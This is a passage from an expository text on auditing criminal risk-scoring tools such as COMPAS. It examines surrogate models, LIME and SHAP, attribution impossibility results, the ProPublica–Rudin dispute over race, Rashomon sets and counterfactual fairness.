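COMPAS belongs in the bottom right cell. In the earlier example, the tool counts unemployment but not race. A surrogate fitted without the unemployment answers would show the same spurious 0.2 in its race curve as the regression did, which is why Rudin and colleagues criticise surrogates fitted to incomplete data. If the tool also subtracted 0.2 from everyone in the first group, the surrogate's race curve would be flat even though the tool used race directly.

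When other inputs almost determine race, many surrogates fit about equally well, some putting the weight on race and others on neighbourhood. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the model faithfully, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every input in order. Retraining with a different random seed can change which input comes first, and 68 percent of 77 public datasets showed this instability. An auditor should therefore refit the surrogate many times and report how much the weight on race varies. Averaging the refits gives a steadier ranking but leaves interchangeable inputs tied.

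### Explaining one case with LIME and SHAP

A surrogate for all the records is a global surrogate. A defendant usually wants to know what produced one particular score, and a local surrogate tries to answer that by imitating the tool only for cases similar to the defendant's. The standard method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations):

1. Take the person's case and make many altered copies.
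2. Submit the copies to the tool and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the weighted copies.

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, write this as choosing the simple model *g* that minimises

> L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the tool, πₓ the weights around case *x*, *L* the error of the imitation and Ω a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They can vary from run to run because the altered copies are random, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP for this reason among others.

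SHAP divides a score among the inputs by the Shapley rule described earlier. To do so it needs a value for every set of inputs, including sets that leave some inputs out. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the usual definition:

> v(S) = average of f(the person's values for the inputs in S, another person's values for the rest)

The average is over a sample of other people, called the background. The contributions then add up to the person's score minus the average background score.

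In a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the background average. OxRec's total for violent reoffending has a weight of −1.364 for being a woman. If 10 percent of the background are women, sex contributes −1.23 to a woman's total and +0.14 to a man's, and the difference between the two is the weight.

The result depends on whether SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from everyone or only from people who resemble the person being scored. Suppose a tool's score is the number of prior arrests, and two equally large groups average 1 and 3 arrests. Someone in the second group with 3 arrests scores one point above the overall average of 2.

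| Missing inputs come from | Credit to arrests | Credit to group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (marginal SHAP) | 1 | 0 |
| People who share the known inputs (conditional SHAP) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Conditional SHAP gives the group credit because group membership helps predict the number of arrests. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that marginal SHAP always gives zero to an input the model doesn't use, whereas conditional SHAP may not. An auditor testing for direct use of an input should therefore choose marginal SHAP, and should ask which version a vendor used before interpreting its figure for race. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can mislead people about the source of discrimination when it splits credit between a protected attribute and its proxies.

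LIME and SHAP submit invented cases to the tool, so they require query access. An auditor who has only records could apply them to a global surrogate instead, but the results would explain the surrogate, not the tool. For COMPAS, that explanation would include the surrogate's error of about 2 deciles.

### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether a user can learn from such explanations how a model would respond to a changed input. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the background. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

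Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near a given case, for instance that the score rises with some input or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that the user answers correctly when one description or the other is true, taking the worst case over all the models that fit it. If the user sees only the contributions, then

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

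A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than a coin flip.

For any local behaviour and any contribution, the proof constructs a model that has both. To see why this is possible, suppose the score depends only on age and falls steadily as people get older. By completeness, the contribution of age must equal the person's score minus the average score. For someone with an average score, age therefore contributes zero, even though it is the tool's only input and one more year would lower the score. Likewise, a positive contribution doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the score.

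Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and larger ones on three image datasets. They used the explanations to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but it also failed in many cases.

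The theorem applies only to classes of models that can vary freely away from the case in question, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods recover a linear model exactly. OxRec's total is therefore outside the theorem's scope. Inputs with only two values are also outside it, because the theorem requires inputs that can take more than a few values.

SHAP can still miss direct use of a yes-or-no attribute, however. Suppose a tool adds 1 point for members of group B who have a job, subtracts 3 for those who don't, and gives everyone in group A zero. Half the people are in each group, and half of each group have a job. For an employed member of group B, the contribution of group is

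> ½ × (−1 − (−0.5)) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0

although changing the group alone would change the score by a point. For an unemployed member of group B, the contribution is −1, so an auditor who looked at many cases would notice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 queries. Testing the effect of a race field with two values takes only two queries per case, using the perturbation test. An auditor who has enough access to run SHAP can run that test instead and get a direct answer.

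### Can explanations detect use of a protected attribute?

Recent studies have tested how well LIME and SHAP do this, mostly on census and credit data. In a 2026 study, Hwang, Lee and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and the same person, changing only the random background sample of 100 people. For one applicant whom a credit model confidently rejected, the three most important inputs were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. They found such changes across several datasets and types of model, and recommend treating a single SHAP result as one draw from a range of possible results.

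The importance SHAP assigns to an input also depends on how the analyst codes it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that grouping ages into bands or merging racial categories can greatly reduce the importance of age or race. Merging white and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. A vendor could use this to hide the use of a protected attribute, so an auditor should compute the explanation from the original categories.

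Papanikou and colleagues tested whether LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's predictions, reveal bias in models that predict income from American census data. Both methods generally showed that sex, one of the inputs, helped men and hurt women, but their estimates of the effect's size differed. On the oldest dataset, the average contribution of sex differed between men and women by 0.132 according to LIME and 0.014 according to SHAP. On data from Louisiana, where the model's predictions were most unequal, the figures were 0.216 and 0.194. Averaging the absolute values of the contributions made sex look about equally important for both groups and hid that it counted against women.

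An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be poor at detecting bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate speech classifiers, found no clear link between how faithful an explanation was and how well it detected racial bias. A vendor's evidence that its explanations are faithful therefore does not show that they would reveal the use of race.

When Papanikou and colleagues retrained their models without sex as an input, the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions fell from 16.5 to 15.2 percentage points on the oldest dataset and from 25.6 to 12.9 in Louisiana. On the oldest dataset, marital status and family relationship, which are strongly correlated with sex, now had more weight in the SHAP results. The researchers could see this shift because they had trained the model with and without sex. An outside auditor normally has only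 the finished tool, and a large contribution from marital status would not by itself show that marital status was a proxy for sex.

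## The dispute over race in COMPAS, premise by premise

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants in Broward County received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants of the same sex and age band with similar criminal records. Many readers took this as proof that the tool depends on race, either directly or through a proxy. Getting from the finding to that conclusion takes three further premises. Written out in full, the argument runs:

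1. Among defendants who are alike on the recorded facts, Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants.
2. The regression gives the effect of each recorded fact the right mathematical form.
3. The records contain every input that matters to the score.
4. No model without race reproduces the scores equally well.
5. Therefore COMPAS scores depend on race.

Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression and got much the same result, so the finding is not in doubt. The critics disputed the premises. Northpointe complained of "misspecified regression models" soon after publication. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS itself is biased.

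### ProPublica's regression

Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants, with a medium or high score as the outcome. The inputs were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person faced a new charge within two years. A second regression did the same for the violent score, using 4,020 defendants. The main coefficients were:

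| Input | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 0.477 | 0.659 |
| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 1.308 | 3.146 |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | −1.356 | −1.742 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.138 |
| Misdemeanour, compared with felony | −0.311 | −0.164 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.934 |
| Female | 0.221 | −0.729 |

The race coefficients are six to seven times their standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

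ProPublica said that the test had "isolated the effect of race", and that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher general score and 77 percent more likely to get a higher violent score. These percentages apply only to a man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony and has no priors and no later charge. For him, the general regression gives a 17.9 percent probability of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. The violent regression gives 9.6 and 17.0 percent. For a man under 25 who is otherwise the same, the general figures are 45 and 56 percent, so the Black man is only 27 percent more likely to get the higher score. The race coefficient is the same for both age groups, but the percentage difference shrinks as the starting probability rises.

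The control for later charges is odd, because nobody knows about those charges when the software calculates the score. It makes sense for testing whether scores overstate the risk of Black defendants, since the two groups reoffend at different rates. It is less useful for studying how the tool works, where it can only be a rough stand-in for answers that predict reoffending but are missing from the records.

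### The shape of the age effect

ProPublica's three age bands treat a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old as the same age. This would be wrong whether the score falls with age in a straight line, as in the formula in Northpointe's guide, or along a curve, so the premise about mathematical form fails either way. How much this matters depends on how COMPAS actually treats age, which Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to work out.

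They looked at the lowest raw score at each age rather than the average. Older and younger people may give different answers about work or drugs, and an average would mix those unseen answers into the age effect. The lowest score avoids this if every other term can only add to the score, because someone with nothing added gets the score that age alone produces.

Most people whose scores lay on the floor had been arrested for the first time, so their current age equalled their age at first arrest. The guide's formula would then make the floor a straight line whose slope is the sum of the two age weights. The actual floor was a curve, steep for young people and flatter for older ones.

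Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people per score whose recorded ages looked wrong. They then fitted connected straight lines to the lowest scores among people with no known criminal history, using 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent one. For the general score the result was:

> up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
>
> from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
>
> above 49.82: −0.021 × age − 1.534

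The violent score falls by 0.205 a year until about 22, then by 0.070, 0.040 and finally 0.026 a year.

These curves show how ProPublica's age bands could produce a race coefficient on their own. The median ages of Black and white defendants, 27 and 33, both fall in the band from 25 to 45, so the regression treats them as the same age. But the curve gives the 27-year-old a general score 0.34 higher, which is more than one decile in the middle of the scale. For the violent score, an 18-year-old gets 0.92 more than a 24-year-old in the same band. Wherever Black defendants are younger than white defendants within a band, the race coefficient includes part of the age effect. These examples do not show how much of the 0.477 comes from age, since that depends on everyone's ages and not just the medians.

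#### What the reconstruction assumes

The method rests on four assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- Only the two age terms can lower the score.
- At any given age, the lowest score goes to someone whose first arrest was at that age and who adds nothing on any subscale.
- At most ages, the records include at least one such person.

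The last assumption is the hardest to check. At most ages, Rudin and colleagues found people with zeros on every item they could reconstruct, but they did not have these people's answers about work, schooling or drugs. They argue indirectly that those answers were zeros too. At many ages several people, up to six for the general score and seven for the violent one, shared exactly the same lowest score, and these lowest scores followed a smooth curve. If some of these people had non-zero answers, the lowest scores would vary irregularly from age to age.

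They also checked whether the curve appeared only because the data contain more young people, since a larger group tends to have more extreme values. When they drew at most 150 people from each age, the floor barely changed.

Among the youngest defendants, the apparent steep dependence on age could still come partly from the Vocation/Education subscale. If nearly every 18-year-old gives some answer about work or schooling that adds to the score, the floor at 18 includes those points, and the floor would still be smooth and shared by several people. This matters for race only if that answer differs between Black and white teenagers, and no outsider can tell whether it does.

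### What was left after subtracting age

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, age at first arrest and, in half the models, race. They used a linear model and three more flexible methods: random forests, boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and support vector machines. The figures are root mean squared errors in raw-score points, from the final version of the article.

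| | Linear | Random forest | Boosting | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| General, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violent, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violent, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

They concluded that adding race does not improve the predictions, and hypothesised that race makes little or no difference to the score among people of the same age and record.

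The table supports a more cautious reading. Race lowered the error in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 3 percent. That sounds negligible, but the error is a poor gauge of how far apart two groups are. Suppose two equally large groups differ by *b* on average, and nothing else in the data predicts the difference. A model that ignores the groups is off by an extra *b*/2 for everyone, which adds

> b² / 4

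to the average squared error. In the linear model for the general score, the squared error fell from 0.328 to 0.316 when race went in. Since about half the defendants are Black, a fall of that size corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.22. The same sum for the other seven pairs gives gaps between 0.17 and 0.25. In the middle of the general scale, 0.2 is about one decile.

A gap of this size does not show that COMPAS uses race. Some of it may come from flaws in the age curve, because race and age are correlated in these data. Rudin and colleagues checked the curve by adding age back as an input, which should not lower the errors if the curve already captured the effect of age. For the general score, adding age lowered the errors by 0.003 to 0.006, compared with 0.009 to 0.015 for race. For the violent score, age helped about as much as race did, so that score's curve may have missed part of the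 effect of age.

The errors are also large in absolute terms. Even the best models are off by half a raw-score point, which is more than two deciles in the middle of the general scale. A computer program calculates COMPAS scores, so apart from typing mistakes they contain no noise, and a model with the right inputs could reproduce them exactly. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder. Rudin and colleagues list possible reasons, including errors in their data, differences in how the county counts prior offences, and inconsistent calculation of the scores. They also note that much of the score may come from answers they had never seen.

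### Inputs that no outsider has seen

Suppose a tool's score is twice an index of employment trouble, and nothing else goes into it:

> score = 2 × employment trouble

The index averages 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, so the average scores are 1.2 and 0.6. An auditor who has people's race but not the index will find a race coefficient of 0.6, although race is not an input. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In general,

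> race coefficient = direct effect of race + weight of the missing input × gap in the missing input

where the gap is the average difference between the groups among people who are alike on everything the auditor has measured. The auditor observes only the left-hand side. With a gap of 0.3, all of the following tools produce the same coefficient.

| Weight on employment trouble | Points added for race | Race coefficient without the index |
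|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The tool in the last row lowers one group's scores, yet that group still ends up with higher scores. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the four tools, because a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6.

The coefficient also depends on which controls are included. If people with more employment trouble also have more arrests, the gap is smaller among people with equal arrest counts. If it shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the race coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the tool has not changed.

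The Broward data lack all 22 items on work, schooling and drugs. This undermines ProPublica's regression and the race curve that Tan and colleagues found with their surrogate model. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) apply the same point to ProPublica's paired cases in their rejoinder to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. In one pair, a white defendant scored 1 and a Black defendant with a seemingly lighter record scored 6. Questionnaire answers missing from the data could explain such a difference, and so could errors in the data. ProPublica had listed three drink-driving offences for the white defendant, but the county's online records showed two cases, both from the same day.

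The objection also applies to part of Rudin and colleagues' own work. Their age curve avoids the problem because it comes from the lowest scores, but their models of the remainder are ordinary regressions on incomplete data. The gap of about 0.2 could therefore come from unseen answers, race, or both. They reasoned that the missing subscales are highly correlated with race, so including race should have improved the predictions a good deal if those subscales mattered in a racially uneven way. But they assumed this correlation, without the answers needed to measure it.

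#### Using the lowest scores to test for direct use

An auditor could also use the idea behind the age curve to test for race. If the software added a fixed amount for every Black defendant, the lowest scores of Black defendants would be that amount above those of white defendants of the same age. The auditor could detect this gap without seeing the defendants' answers, as long as each group included people with nothing added on any subscale. At ages where several people share exactly the same lowest score, the auditor might only need to look up their race. Finding both Black and white defendants among them would be strong evidence against a fixed race term.

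The evidence would be limited because the general curve is based on 100 people whose ages span several decades. It also couldn't be used to assess proxies, because people on the floor are by definition those whose answers add nothing to their scores.

### Equally good models with and without race

A regression produces a single best-fitting formula, but others may fit almost as well while relying on different inputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) therefore studies the whole set of models that fit nearly as well as the best one. It calls this a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

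They first measure how much one model relies on an input. They give each person the input value of another person drawn at random, leave everything else as it was, and see how much worse the predictions become:

> model reliance = average error with the input scrambled / average error with the input intact

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input. If the average squared error rises from 4 to 6 after scrambling, the reliance is 1.5. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among all the models in the set:

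> Rashomon set = all models in the class with average error ≤ reference model's error + ε
>
> model class reliance = [lowest reliance in the set, highest reliance in the set]

The analyst chooses the class of models and the tolerance ε. A wider class or a larger tolerance can only widen the range.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS scores in Broward County, using a class of models flexible enough to capture nonlinear effects and interactions between inputs. For race and sex together, the range was 1.00 to 1.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.73. For the inputs they regarded as admissible, the upper end was 3.61. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

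The lower end refutes the premise that every good model needs race, since at least one model predicts the scores nearly as well as the best without relying on race or sex. But the upper end leaves room for a considerable effect. For a best-fitting linear model and two equally large groups, their formula for reliance reduces to

> reliance = 1 + b² / (2 × average squared error)

where *b* is the race coefficient. With the squared error of 0.316 from the linear model of the general score, a coefficient of 0.2 gives a reliance of 1.06, and a coefficient of 0.6 gives 1.57. The comparison is rough, because the published range covers race and sex together and comes from a different class of models. Still, it shows that a reliance near the top of the range could mean a difference of about three deciles for people in the middle of the scale.

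To apply the range to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues must also assume that their class of models contains at least one well-performing model that relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does. This is a weaker assumption than that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but nobody outside equivant can check it.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version that avoids unlikely combinations of inputs by swapping values only between people who match on the other inputs. It usually gives a range closer to 1, but it is harder to estimate because exact matches are rare.

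*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) argued that ProPublica's conclusion was unwarranted because other models might explain COMPAS well without race. It then searched logistic regressions and decision trees fitted to data on 7,214 Broward defendants, and found good models of both kinds that do not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not. These results show that a tool could do without race, which is useful for a court to know, but they are not evidence about what COMPAS does, because the models predicted reoffending rather than COMPAS scores.

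#### Models that agree on scores but not on weights

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) shows that a model's predictions reveal little about its weights. The study uses data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and collected 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. Each model applies whole-number weights to up to 43 facts about a prisoner.

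The weights varied widely from model to model, but two models drawn at random gave the same prediction 91 percent of the time for 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed on about 70 percent of these people. For the other 30 percent, most of them close to the cut-off between the two predictions, the result depended on which model was used.

Similar accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone, and Singh and Castillo use this to derive a lower limit on agreement. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35 percent of people, the limit is 54 percent. The Catalan models agreed far more than that because they mostly made mistakes about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements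 also helped, since no model could lower a prisoner's risk because of an adverse fact. They note that earlier studies, which required only accuracy, often found much more disagreement on standard datasets, including COMPAS.

When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with models chosen for accuracy alone, this cut the false positive rate from 43 to 28 percent but raised the false negative rate from 17 to 31 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 65 to 71 percent, largely because most of the people released did not reoffend.

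These models predict reoffending and do not imitate an existing tool, but the lesson also applies to COMPAS. If models with very different weights can make the same prediction in nine cases out of ten, a surrogate that matches most COMPAS scores may still weigh race quite differently from COMPAS.

### equivant's reply and the other commentaries

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the final article in 2020 with six commentaries, including one from equivant by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza. According to the rejoinder by Rudin and colleagues, which quotes and describes that commentary, Jackson and Mendoza make three points relevant to race.

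Jackson and Mendoza said that the article had mistaken "a clearly informal description" in the practitioners' guide for the complete model, and that transformations of the inputs were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description is an equation. They also took the reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age before weighting it, as their curve suggested:

> violent raw score = −w₁ × f(age) − w₂ × g(age at first arrest) + the subscale terms

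Here *f* and *g* are transformations that equivant has not published. The reply does not confirm this, but it means outsiders can no longer rely on the straight-line description. That further weakens ProPublica's regression, and it weakens any other analysis that assumed the guide was accurate.

A second objection was that the test of the age curve kept age at first arrest as an input in every model, including those that supposedly had no age information. This criticism is fair because age at first arrest gives a good deal of information about current age. The models "without age" could have recovered some of that information, and the test could then have missed an age effect left in the remainder. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and found none.

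Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the article had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues reran part of the analysis, treating all charges with the same date as one arrest. The lowest remainders then rose somewhat more clearly with criminal history, and the researchers now thought that cleaner data might show how COMPAS uses that history. When a regression uses a poor measure of criminal history, other inputs correlated with the true history, including race, pick up some of its effect. Part of the race gap in the remainder may therefore come from the article's miscounting of criminal history.

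According to the reply, every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues objected that the person being scored does not have this access. If the reply is accurate, though, a sheriff's office or probation department could settle much of this dispute without running a regression. The company was also trying to make its model public under a patent, according to the rejoinder.

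The other commentators said less about whether COMPAS depends on race. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett noted that the judge in a case like Loomis's understands the score no better than the defence does. Sarah Desmarais, who studies risk assessment, thought COMPAS gets too much attention, given the many alternatives without its flaws. Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, agreed that transparency is important but argued that a simple public formula is not enough, because a risk estimate is only one part of a decision that no formula describes. She also cited studies that had exposed unfair systems using simple statistics, without access to the model. Rudin and colleagues replied that an open formula would at least have prevented this argument. They doubted that ProPublica would have written its story about a tool that everyone knew was a simple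 function of age and criminal history.

### What survives

ProPublica's finding holds as a description of the scores in Broward County, but it does not show that COMPAS depends on race. The age bands were too coarse, 22 relevant answers were missing, and models that omit race predict the scores almost as well.

The evidence also doesn't show that COMPAS is independent of race. The abstract of an early version of the article said that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race", and the final abstract from Rudin and colleagues adds "other than through age and criminal history." Both statements are about what we must conclude from the evidence. In this sense, a tool that adds points for race also "does not necessarily" depend on race if a model without race happens to predict its scores fairly well. The claim that COMPAS is independent of race is about the software itself, and supporting it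 would require evidence that rules out such a tool.

The added words also matter, because they exclude two routes by which race can affect the score. For example, racial differences in policing can affect the score through arrest counts, but an analysis that controls for criminal history will not count this effect as dependence on race.

The unseen subscales could contain proxies for race even if the race gap in the remainder is small, because their effects can partly cancel. Suppose the answers about work raise the scores of Black defendants by 0.5 on average compared with white defendants of the same age and record, while the answers about drugs lower them by 0.3. The gap in the remainder would be 0.2, about what the published errors imply. Anyone who saw only that gap would call the dependence on race weak, even though the work answers alone would move people in the middle of the scale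 by more than two deciles.

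## Counterfactual probing: what would have changed the score

Auditors use the word "counterfactual" for three different questions. The first is whether the score changes when the auditor edits only the race field, which is the perturbation test for direct use of race. The second is what smallest change to a person's record would have changed the result, and the answer is a counterfactual explanation. The third is what the person would have scored if their race had been different and everything it affects had changed accordingly, and the answer is a causal counterfactual.

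A small example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose people in groups A and B behave alike, but the police watch group B more closely, so everyone in it has one extra arrest on record:

> recorded arrests = offending + 1 (for group B only)
>
> score = recorded arrests / 2

Offending here means the number of arrests a person would have under ordinary policing. The tool labels a score of 2 or more as high risk. A man in group B has 4 recorded arrests, so he scores 2.

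| Question | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the race field matter? | The field alone | No, he still scores 2 |
| What would have changed the result? | As little as possible | With 3 arrests he would not be high risk |
| What would he have scored in group A? | His group and everything it affects | 1.5 |

Changing the race field doesn't affect the score because the formula has no race term. The causal counterfactual score is 0.5 lower because a man in group A who behaved the same way would have one fewer arrest. The counterfactual explanation also uses 3 arrests, but it would be the same even if policing had nothing to do with the fourth arrest.

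### The smallest change that alters the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the result instead of explaining the formula. The aim was to let people understand and contest an automated decision without the owner having to disclose how the software works.

To find the explanation, a computer searches for an invented case x′ that is close to the real case x and gets a target score y′:

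> find the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the real case. The computer solves this repeatedly with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

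> d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values for input *k* typically lie from the median. A change therefore costs less if the input varies widely in the population. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change only a few inputs.

One test of counterfactual probing used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 had a prediction of −0.77, where 0 was average. The search for the closest inputs that would raise this prediction to 0 gave a different answer for each way of measuring distance.

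| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each input's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first counterfactual is useless because it gives an impossible grade average, the result of treating a change of one grade point as no bigger than a change of one exam point. The last can be put in a readable sentence: "If your exam score were 33.5 and you were white, you would have an average prediction."

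A counterfactual explanation that changes a student's race is evidence that the network treats the student differently because of race. Changing race adds to the distance from the student's original data, so the closest counterfactual would have left race unchanged if it had no effect. But an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race is irrelevant. For three white students scored by the same network, the explanations mentioned only their exam scores.

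The distance formula also fails when more than half of the people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, because the MAD for that question is zero and the formula divides by it. Somebody then has to choose how much changing that answer adds to the distance. Suppose a tool adds half a point for each arrest and 1 point for being in group B, and labels 3 points or more as high risk. A member of group B with 4 arrests has exactly 3 points, so either removing an arrest or changing the group would change the label. If the MAD for arrests is 2, removing one adds 0.5 to the distance. The explanation will then name only the arrest if changing the group adds 1, and only the group if it adds 0.25. A vendor who sets these values could keep race out of such explanations, so an auditor should test the race field directly.

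The explanation is most useful to a defendant as a guide to which answers to check. If one arrest fewer would have changed the result, that arrest is worth verifying first. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a similar mistake in his COMPAS assessment. The explanation is less useful as advice, because nobody can undo an arrest. Wachter and colleagues also treat the inputs as independent, so their method does not account for the possibility that finding a job, for example, might also change a person's income and neighbourhood. To detect systematic bias, they recommend large statistical analyses over explanations of single decisions.

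### The score had race been different

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use the causal counterfactual to define a fair prediction. They start from a causal model, which has an equation for each observed fact and a set of background facts *U* that nothing else in the model causes. In the arrests example, offending is the background fact. The calculation has three steps:

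1. Work out the background facts from the person's record. A member of group B with 4 arrests has an offending level of 3.
2. Set the group to A and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The person now has 3 arrests and a score of 1.5.

In a more realistic model, the first step gives a range of possible background facts with a probability for each, so the last step gives a range of scores. A tool is counterfactually fair if, for everyone, that range is the same whichever group the model puts them in:

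> P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here *Ŷ* is the score, *A* is the protected attribute and *X* is the person's other recorded facts. The arrow means the model sets the attribute to a given value. The equation must hold for every score *y* and every alternative value *a′*.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a tool meets this definition if it uses only facts that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Offending is such a fact in the example, but arrests are not. Nobody records offending, but someone who trusts the model can recover it by subtracting the extra arrest. The corrected tool reverses both test results for the man in group B:

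| Tool | Effect of editing the race field from B to A | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests / 2 | None | 0.5 lower |
| (Arrests − 1 for group B) / 2 | 0.5 higher | No change |

The corrected tool must take each person's race as an input, so a rule against all direct use of race would forbid the correction that counterfactual fairness requires.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, the insurer can remove the overcharge by including race as an input.

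### What queries cannot verify

The figure of 0.5 depends on the assumption that policing adds an arrest for everyone in group B. An auditor with unlimited queries would learn that the score is half the number of arrests. But the tool takes arrests as given, so no query can reveal how policing and a person's own conduct led to 4 arrests.

In a second world, the police treat both groups alike, but people in group B are younger and therefore offend more, which raises their average by one arrest. Race does not determine anyone's age, so a member of group B with 4 arrests would also have had 4 in group A, and the causal counterfactual is zero. If the auditor has data only on group, arrests and scores, the two worlds can look identical. Adding age to the data would distinguish them, but some other unrecorded difference could make the worlds just as hard to tell apart.

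Even knowing the average effect of policing would not settle one defendant's case. Suppose half of group A have 2 arrests and half have 3, while half of group B have 3 and half have 4. Two causal models fit these figures:

| | Arrests in group A | Arrests in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, half the people | 2 | 3 |
| Model 1, the other half | 3 | 4 |
| Model 2, half the people | 2 | 4 |
| Model 2, the other half | 3 | 3 |

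In both models, being in group B adds one arrest on average. But for someone in group B with 4 arrests, moving to group A lowers the score by 0.5 in the first model and by 1 in the second. For someone in group B with 3 arrests, it lowers the score by 0.5 in the first and not at all in the second.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is "a strong assumption". An auditor who reports a causal counterfactual should state the model and show how the result changes under plausible alternatives. Outside evidence, such as the research on drug use and arrests that Johndrow and Lum cite, can make one model more credible than another.

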